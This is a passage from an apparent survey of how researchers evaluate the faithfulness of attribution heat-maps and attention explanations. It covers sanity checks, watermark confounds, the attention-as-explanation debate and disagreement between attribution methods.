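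For text, researchers compare the scores with words that people have marked, using average precision or similar measures. For images, they usually check whether the map locates the object. The pointing game counts a success if the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. To compute intersection over union, researchers highlight the pixels that score above some threshold, then divide the number of highlighted pixels on the object by the number of pixels that are highlighted, on the object, or both. Relevance mass is the share of the total score that falls on the object. If the object has K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on it.

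These measures can give very different scores to the same map. Suppose a horse covers 20 of an image's 100 pixels, and a map assigns 30 percent of its total score to one pixel in the horse's eye and spreads the other 70 percent evenly over 70 background pixels. The map scores a hit in the pointing game and has a relevance mass of 0.3. Its rank accuracy is 1/20, and its intersection over union is 1/90 if every non-zero pixel counts as highlighted.

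Researchers can also ask people how good an explanation is, and Baer and colleagues tested how informative such ratings are. Their 200 participants had to predict how a simulated AI would classify time series. Depending on the group, the heat-map overlapped by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent with the region that determined the classification. Participants practised on 20 examples with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Predictions were less accurate at 70 and 55 percent than at 100 percent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that ratings are least informative when the explanation may be wrong, which is when people most need them.

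Researchers in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, judge attribution maps almost entirely by appearance, according to Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. When they covered the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much the model's confidence fell, they found differences between methods that looking at the maps had not revealed.

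### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't know how the model reached its decision, so they can't tell whether the explanation describes it correctly. For the same reason, nobody can write correct explanations to compare a method's output with. People can only judge plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems right for the task.

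An explanation should also work for wrong predictions, but annotators mark words that support the correct label. The classifier did not detect the joke in the nap review and labeled it positive. An annotator who knows the right answer would mark "nap", but a faithful explanation of the mistake might give "nap" no weight, and that explanation would score worse when compared with the annotation.

Measuring whether explanations help people perform a task does not establish that they show what the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

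Whether an explanation is faithful matters most when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg went further later in 2020, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, which treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

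The argument is sound as far as measurement goes. It does not apply when an experimenter knows from another source which features a model uses. It also does not show that plausibility is useless as evidence, because plausibility could be evidence of what a model uses without measuring it. Whether a plausible map is evidence depends on how often unfaithful methods produce plausible maps, which researchers can test by experiment.

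### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed its saliency maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned. Their main model was the image classifier Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

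Saliency and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse heat-map. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of saliency that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass, and Guided GradCAM multiplies Guided Backprop's map by GradCAM's. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from these two methods stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomized. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the code that had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomized. In their own tests, Guided Backprop's map still stayed the same after they randomized the last layer, which determines the predicted class.

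In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. The networks' accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit also remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and input times gradient. An analyst who saw only these maps could have mistaken them for explanations of a working model.

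Integrated Gradients and input times gradient also had mixed results in the weight test. After several stages of randomization, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the rank correlation between absolute scores before and after randomization remained high. But the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose three pixels have brightness 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and a linear model has weights 1, −1 and 1. Input times gradient gives (1, −0.6, 0.2). If randomization changes the weights to −1, 1 and 1, the scores become (−1, 0.6, 0.2). The absolute values are unchanged, so Spearman's rho between them is 1, while rho between the signed scores is −1. Over many random choices of signs, the signed correlation averages zero, but the absolute scores always follow brightness. A black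 pixel has a value of zero and scores zero under any weights, so a digit on a black background stays visible in the attribution. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), input times gradient produces a visible 3 from an image of a 3 for each of the ten digit classes.

DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP also multiply by the difference between input and baseline. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that both methods responded to randomization when this factor was removed. For Integrated Gradients, removing it cut the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomization almost in half. (Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares local patterns in two images and is 1 when they are identical.) Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor.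 But without it, DeepLIFT returns only its multipliers, which do not add up to the change in output. The result is evidence that the multipliers depend on the model, but much of the shape of the maps users normally see can still come from the input image.

The problem was much smaller for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer, and both versions of Integrated Gradients soon gave scores unrelated to the originals, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A word's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding dimensions. These dimensions have no visible pattern to carry over into the scores, and the positive and negative terms cancel. Conclusions about images may therefore not hold for text.

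### Why some rules redraw the picture

Guided Backprop fails for a different reason, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out mathematically. They compared it with saliency and with DeconvNet, an older method for projecting a network's activity back onto the image. As Simonyan and colleagues had shown, DeconvNet differs from the ordinary gradient essentially only at the ReLU units. If r is the gradient that arrives at such a unit from above, the three methods pass on:

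- saliency: r if the unit was active, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: r if r is positive, otherwise 0
- Guided Backprop: r if the unit was active and r is positive, otherwise 0

In a convolutional layer with random filters, each filter is applied to a small patch of the image, and its unit is active if the weighted sum of the patch is positive. For a two-pixel patch (1, 0) and the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the first two are active. Their average is (1, 0), the patch itself. This happens because active filters are by definition those that point roughly in the patch's direction.

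Both saliency and Guided Backprop add up the active filters, each multiplied by the gradient from the layer above. In a random network, these gradients are positive as often as negative, so the terms in saliency cancel and leave noise. Guided Backprop discards the negative gradients, so the remaining terms add up in the direction of the image patch. Nie and colleagues prove that, with enough filters, Guided Backprop approximately reproduces the input image in a random three-layer convolutional network, whichever class it is supposed to explain. DeconvNet does something similar when the network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood.

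In a trained network, the recovery is partial. The convolutional layers filter out patches that lack certain patterns, such as edges, which removes much of the background and leaves a clean drawing of the object. This drawing looks more like an explanation than a full copy of the image would. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the map was almost the same whether the final dense layers were trained or random. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, but the maps from Guided Backprop and DeconvNet hardly changed.

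Sixt and colleagues found another mechanism in methods that pass back only positive contributions, including a common variant of LRP. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices generally approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same result. Suppose each layer has two units and multiplies by

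[0.8 0.3]
[0.2 0.7]

An explanation of class A starts with all the credit on the first unit, (1, 0), and an explanation of class B starts with all of it on the second, (0, 1). After one layer, the scores are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). After five layers, they are about (0.61, 0.39) and (0.58, 0.42). After ten layers, both are (0.60, 0.40) to two decimals, so at that precision the map no longer depends on which class the user asked about.

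Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence with 200 images on each of several networks. On VGG-16, the positive-only LRP variant produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Of the modified backpropagation rules they tested, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well. Methods that use true gradients or treat the model as a black box do not show this convergence.

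Even methods without the problem produced partly similar maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one, with a similarity (SSIM) between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why the failures went unnoticed for so long. Researchers could always blame the network for a strange map. In some applications, a map that doesn't depend on the later layers may do little harm, for instance when simple local features are enough to recognize Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan. And the images in the standard datasets usually contain only one labelled object.

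### An objection to the choice of tasks

The prevalence of single objects in images also led Yona and Greenfeld (2021) to criticize the randomization test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. The correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network with a reasonable architecture may respond to the digit too. Similar maps from the two networks would then not be evidence against the method.

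Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter uses, so a comparison on one kind of task can't isolate the effect of the model on the map. They propose averaging over tasks. For an image x, with S(x; M) for the map that a method produces for model M, the effect of training is

Λ(x) = Σ over tasks t of [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

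where M_t is a model trained on task t and M′ is a random model. The original test includes only natural tasks in this sum.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the trained and the random model should respond to different things. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99 percent accuracy. Another task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the one from a certain group of classes. In all the examples shown, both saliency and Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant part of the image for the trained network and produced a different map for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason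 to prefer saliency to Guided Backprop, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

The experiments show that Guided Backprop's map can depend on training, which contradicts the broadest reading of the 2018 results. But they rely on example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores over a whole dataset, and they compare networks that differ in every layer. Nie and colleagues' theory allows for such changes, because training alters the convolutional filters and therefore which patches survive. The more damaging findings concern a single trained network, where Guided Backprop's map stays nearly the same when the last layer is random or the user asks about another class. A direct test would be to train one network to recognize both espresso and baboons, then compare its map for "espresso" with its map for "baboon".

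Both sides agree that a method can't explain a model if its output doesn't depend on that model. Passing a test for this dependence proves little, since a map can change with the model's weights and still be wrong about what the model does with them.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues revisited the watermark story in a controlled experiment. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent logo appeared on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the class. In the balanced version, half of each class had the logo, which made it useless for prediction. The third version had no logos. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random initializations.

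The networks trained on confounded data relied on the logo. Their AUROC, a measure of classification performance that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.92 on confounded test data but 0.79 on balanced data. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three versions. The networks that relied on the logo were therefore the most accurate on confounded test data, so high accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a model uses the animal.

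Clark and colleagues then explained every test image twice, with and without the logo. They divided the average absolute score in the logo's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 with the logo and around 1 without it for all three kinds of network. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, it should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained among the confounded and balanced networks.

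| Method | Logo present in the test image | Logo informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (DeconvNet) | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

When the analysis included networks that had never seen a logo, the logo's presence in the test image explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in scores. These networks gave the logo the highest scores of all. An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, also scored the logo's area higher when the logo was there.

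To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same. With GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, the bright logo now lowered the scores in its area instead of raising them. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still scored the logo higher. A further study used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and changed the lightness of whole images. For every method except Deconvolution, the share of importance given to the lightness channel rose and fell with the test image's brightness, largely regardless of what lightness had meant in training.

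Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience influences attributions far more than what the model has learned does. Their comparison of confounded and balanced networks is strong evidence for this, because the two differed clearly in how much they relied on the logo but barely in their attribution scores for it. The evidence from networks that had never seen a logo is weaker. Those networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on plain images to 0.85 on confounded ones, so the unfamiliar logo did affect some of their outputs, and a faithful method might correctly mark it. Clark and colleagues ask whether a feature carries information about the class, but they did not measure whether it changes the output for a given image.

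The reversed colours also have a less troubling explanation for some methods. If the baseline is all zeros, reversing the encoding changes the baseline from a black image to a white one. A bright logo differs greatly from black but little from white, so a method that compares the input with the baseline should produce a different attribution. The study used one type of network and did not include plain saliency, DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP may well behave like Integrated Gradients on images, since they multiply by the same difference between input and baseline, but someone would have to test that.

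### When plausibility is evidence

A plausible map supports a method only if such a map is more likely when the method is faithful than when it is not. In terms of odds,

odds of faithful, given a plausible map = prior odds × P(plausible | faithful) / P(plausible | unfaithful)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks a method is equally likely to be faithful or to only detect edges. If the image shows one horse in an empty field, a faithful method and an edge detector would each mark the horse nine times out of ten. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a map that marks the horse leaves the odds even, however convincing it looks. Now suppose the image shows a horse next to a car, and the user asks why the model said "horse". If a faithful method marks only the horse eight times out of ten and an edge detector does so once in ten, a map that marks only the horse raises the odds of faithfulness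 to 8 to 1.

The 2019 watermark map does poorly by this standard. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, LRP with the same settings as in 2019 gave the logo about twice the average importance whether or not the network had learned to use it. The 2019 map may have drawn attention to a real fault, but a similar map would probably have appeared for a sound model. Clark and colleagues established the fault in their cat-and-dog networks by showing that performance dropped when the logo stopped predicting the class.

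Unexpected features can be better evidence of what a model uses than expected ones, provided they do not stand out visually. If a map keeps marking the same dim corner across hundreds of photographs, neither an edge detector nor random noise is a likely cause. For text, a method could match human annotations just by favouring content words over words like "for" and "a", since annotators mark mostly content words. A high overlap with annotations is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked how well such a method would do.

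The advice in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* to check explanations against human intuition therefore needs a control. A user can apply the same method to a randomly initialized copy of the network, or use it to explain the original network's output for a different class, and see whether those maps are just as convincing.

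## The view that faithful methods should agree

A user who can't tell whether a heat-map is faithful can apply a second method to the same prediction and compare the results. Suppose gradients, leave-one-out and a newer method are all meant to measure how much each word matters to the output. If they all do, their rankings of the words should be similar. If the two established methods agree and the new one ranks the words differently, the new one is probably at fault. This check requires no human annotations and no knowledge of how the model works.

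Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used this reasoning against a popular kind of heat-map. Attention is a component of many language models that gives each position in a text a weight. In the models they studied, an encoder turned a text of T words into T vectors h₁ to h_T, and the prediction depended on the weighted sum

h_α = Σ αₜhₜ

where the weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat-map and read the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if this reading is right, two things should follow. The weights should correlate with other measures of feature importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

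### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace tested the first condition on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital notes, sentence pairs and questions about short texts. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that processes the text word by word in both directions, so each position's vector can carry information about the whole text. They also used a simpler "averaging" encoder, in which each vector depends on only one word. For each word in a text, they computed the absolute gradient with the attention weights fixed, and the change in output when they left the word out. They then calculated Kendall's tau between the text's attention weights and each of these two measures. The table gives some of the mean taus, with a range where the mean differs between the two predicted classes.

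| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
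| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

No mean for the BiLSTM was above 0.47 on any dataset. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than either did with attention, except on the sentence pairs. Their tau was on average more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients.

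Jain and Wallace admit that most words in a text hardly matter, and that their more or less random ranking can pull tau down. But they argue that the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and the correlations for the averaging encoder. It didn't lower these as much, so noise alone can't explain the low values.

The results for the averaging encoder suggest a different cause. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "great" also reflects the neighbouring words, so a weight on that position is partly a weight on those words too. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is the cause. Gradients and leave-one-out are also not independent checks, because both measure the effect of changing one word while the rest of the text stays the same. For the three-word function earlier, they give the same scores and the Shapley value is the outlier. If DeepLIFT and Integrated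 Gradients had been the two established methods, leave-one-out would have been the outlier.

Jain and Wallace claim that a consistently poor correlation with several measures, such as gradients and leave-one-out, should give practitioners pause. They do not treat these measures as ground truth, and they call the question of how strong a correlation should be "admittedly subjective".

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

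To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained models. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model had attended strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasized "was" instead and produced practically the same output. They concluded that a heat-map with "waste" on top can't be trusted to show why the model judged the review negative.

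Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed this second part. They called the correlation experiments "convincing" and did not re-examine them. They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, although a trained component computes them in the real model. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

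They proposed four tests, one of which replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey messages, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. If a model does about as well without learned attention, its weights are a poor test case for either side. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on the baseball and hockey messages. But on the other news dataset, where equal weights lowered the score even less, attention had correlations of 0.35 to 0.42 with gradients, so unused attention can't fully explain the low correlations.

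Another test retrains the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. On the diabetes notes, attention varied a good deal for patients without the diagnosis, so the hand-made alternatives for those patients are less impressive.

A third test uses the BiLSTM's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, this network reached an F1 score of 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.

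For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The training minimized

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new model and b the original. The first term measures how far apart their predictions are, the second how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the second counts. Such models exist. On IMDb, one had clearly different attention and an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and the new weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network. On IMDb, it scored 0.700 with them and 0.905 with the original weights.

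These tests judge attention without comparing it with another attribution method. They show that the learned weights are not arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because weights can guide a second network well by marking words that are informative in the data, whether or not the first network relied on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the correlation experiments, so the exchange did not challenge the idea that a faithful explanation should agree with gradients and leave-one-out.

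### Agreement becomes a standard test

Other researchers soon adopted the comparison. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied it to medical records. Neely and colleagues, who named the practice "agreement as evaluation", list several papers that used it to judge new kinds of attention. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) changed how a BiLSTM is trained and cited its attention's higher correlation with Integrated Gradients as a sign of improvement. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) did something similar for transformers, using the effects of blanking out words as the standard. Meister and colleagues (2021) found that forcing attention onto fewer words lowered its agreement with other methods.

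In image recognition, *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights with two gradient-based saliency methods on 10,000 test images. For most images, Kendall's tau was about 0.05 and the cosine similarity was above 0.7. The paper interpreted this as weak consistency and as further reason to doubt attention as an explanation. A cosine of 0.7 is compatible with no agreement, because unrelated lists of positive scores can have a high cosine. For example, if two unrelated lists of scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, which gives a cosine of about 0.75.

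### Five attribution methods on two language models

All these studies took the established methods as the standard. In 2021, Neely and colleagues asked whether those methods would pass the same test. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP with one another and with attention on five datasets. In SST-2 and IMDb, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the Quora dataset, it decides whether two questions are duplicates.

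For each dataset, they trained a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT, using three random seeds for each model. They explained the predictions for 500 randomly chosen test examples per dataset. They used the padding token as the baseline for methods that need one, and 1,000 altered copies of each example for LIME. Because DistilBERT has attention in every layer, they used attention rollout, which combines the layers' attention weights into one score per token.

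The mean tau between attribution methods was 0.4281 on the BiLSTM and 0.1088 on DistilBERT. These means cover eight pairs of methods. They exclude Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, because one method in each pair is built on the other. The table gives the average of the published values for these eight pairs on each dataset, and shows Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT separately.

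| Dataset | Eight pairs, BiLSTM | Eight pairs, DistilBERT | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| MultiNLI | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

On the BiLSTM, the methods agreed fairly well for single-text tasks and much less for pair tasks. On DistilBERT, they agreed poorly for both, and agreement was highest on one of the pair tasks.

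The change was greatest for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on SST-2, where tau fell from 0.8683 on the BiLSTM to 0.0498 on DistilBERT. Someone who had tested both methods only on the BiLSTM would have thought them nearly interchangeable. On DistilBERT, tau for this pair had a standard deviation of 0.19. For two random orderings of a 19-word sentence, about the average length in this dataset, tau has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. So for a typical sentence, a user could infer almost nothing about one method's ranking from the other's.

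Attention agreed weakly with the attribution methods on both models, with a mean tau of 0.1814 on the BiLSTM and 0.1658 on DistilBERT. On the BiLSTM, this again makes attention the outlier, but on DistilBERT the attribution methods agreed better with attention than with one another. DeepLIFT's mean tau there was 0.22 with attention rollout and 0.11 with Integrated Gradients. By the standard Jain and Wallace used against attention, attention would be among the more trustworthy methods on DistilBERT, and Integrated Gradients would be suspect.

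Even closely related methods disagreed. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their mean tau over both models was only 0.2839. On DistilBERT, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP had a mean tau between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the dataset. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are the same calculation when they use a single baseline, so much of their disagreement must come from different settings, such as the choice of baselines. A low correlation can therefore result from the settings as well as from what the methods measure.

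### Why Neely and colleagues rejected the test

Evaluating methods by their agreement means assuming that there is one ideal ranking of the inputs by importance, which nobody can observe, and that a method is better the more closely its ranking correlates with the ideal one. Neely and colleagues doubt this. A ranking describes only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful summaries. Several may also be equally plausible. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, nobody can say which word is more important.

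Neely and colleagues also point out that anyone who accepts the agreement test has to conclude from the DistilBERT results that at most one of the methods comes near the ideal. They take this as a reason to give up the test. But the conclusion could be right, since some popular methods failed basic checks in the experiments with randomized networks. The results do mean that none of these methods can serve as the standard for the others without separate evidence that it is right.

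In 2022, Neely and colleagues added a more practical reason, which is that heat-maps can look similar and still have a tau near zero. In a sentence from SST-2, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", with Integrated Gradients the exception, but the mean tau across all methods was 0.01. In a 20-word sentence, the top word is in only 19 of the 190 pairs of words that tau compares. If two methods agree on the top word and order the rest at random, tau averages 19/190 = 0.1, close to the mean for DistilBERT. If they agree on the top three words and their order, it averages only 54/190, or about 0.28. The low values therefore don't prove that the methods disagreed about the words a user would notice.

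Jain and Wallace had raised the possibility of comparing only the top few words as a remedy, but Neely and colleagues found no systematic way to choose how many words to compare across different models, tasks and datasets.

Neely and colleagues reject the same test in both papers but recommend different replacements. In 2021, they advised using diagnostic tests such as those of Atanasova and colleagues. In 2022, they suggested trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition for the use case, possibly alongside such tests. The later advice returns to judging explanations by their plausibility, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper's remark that many tasks may be too complex for people to judge the importance of single tokens. The 2021 advice is better on this point because a diagnostic test can at least examine the model.

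### What data scientists count as disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their daily work at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84 percent) had often run into disagreements between them. The sample is small and came from groups that specialize in explaining models, so the percentage may not hold for other users.

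Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that the scores themselves are not comparable between methods. Interviewees instead considered two explanations to disagree if the top features were different (mentioned by 21 people), a feature counted for the prediction in one and against it in the other (19), the top features were in a different order (18), or two features of special interest changed places (16). One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan, in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The interviewee would have trusted the model's prediction given the first explanation but not given the second.

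Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look at the k features with the largest absolute scores in each explanation. If A and B are these two sets, feature agreement is the share of features that they have in common:

feature agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

The next three measures count only the common features that meet a further condition. The last two compare the order of a set of features the user selects. The right-hand column shows the results of all six measures for the scores that SHAP and LIME gave to "movie", "for", "a", the second "great" and "nap", with k = 3 and features ranked by absolute value.

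| Measure | What it calculates | SHAP and LIME on the nap review |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that both explanations include | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | the same, but only features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | the same, but only features with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, but only features with the same position and sign | 0 |
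| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho over the selected features | 0.3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of selected features in the same order | 0.6 |

SHAP's top three words are "great", "movie" and "a", while LIME's are "great", "nap" and "movie". The methods share two words, but only "great" has the same rank in both. Both shared words count for "positive" in SHAP and against it in LIME, so the two measures that take sign into account are zero.

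The six measures have different minimum and chance-level scores, so comparing their values directly is misleading. Without ties, pairwise rank agreement equals (1 + τ)/2, so unrelated rankings score about 0.5. Feature agreement depends on the number of features available. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71.

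### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagree in practice: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

For tabular data, Krishna and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and a German dataset with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. With a neural network trained on COMPAS, most of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for at least some defendants. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. But they used the top five of the seven features, so the floors just described probably account for much of the difference.

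Among the gradient-based methods, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Only the second pair multiplies by the input or by its difference from a baseline. Disagreement was generally greater for the loan data than for COMPAS, and at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features and more complex models may increase disagreement.

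The text experiment used an LSTM that sorts news items into four topics, and compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average length. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so fewer than about one in ten of the top words had the same position in both explanations. The plain gradient and input times gradient did better on feature agreement, with 0.61. These results address part of the objection to Kendall's tau, because the disagreement was still serious when the unimportant words were ignored. But rank agreement is strict. If two methods order the top words identically except that one moves the eleventh word to first place, every word changes position and rank agreement drops to zero.

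For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions and agreed closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8977, feature agreement of 0.9535 and signed rank agreement of 0.8193. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement may depend heavily on how finely an explanation divides the image. But they compared different methods on regions than on pixels, so their results can't separate the effect of feature size from the effect of the methods.

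### How users choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 other people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs, and each pair explained the same prediction of the COMPAS network with two different methods. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most highly. Even so, participants said in 68 percent of cases that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

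Participants who saw a disagreement then had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38 percent of these cases they chose neither and answered that it depends. When they did choose, they gave three main reasons. In about a third of the answers they cited the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another third they said that one explanation matched intuition better, and in just under a quarter they said that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data. The first and third reasons don't concern the specific explanation shown, and the second is a judgment of its plausibility.

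Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Another five had no way of resolving the conflict, and several asked researchers for guidance. Only two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation is. Even this may not resolve the conflict, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that faithfulness metrics for explanations on tabular data also conflict with one another.

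## The view that the methods answer different questions

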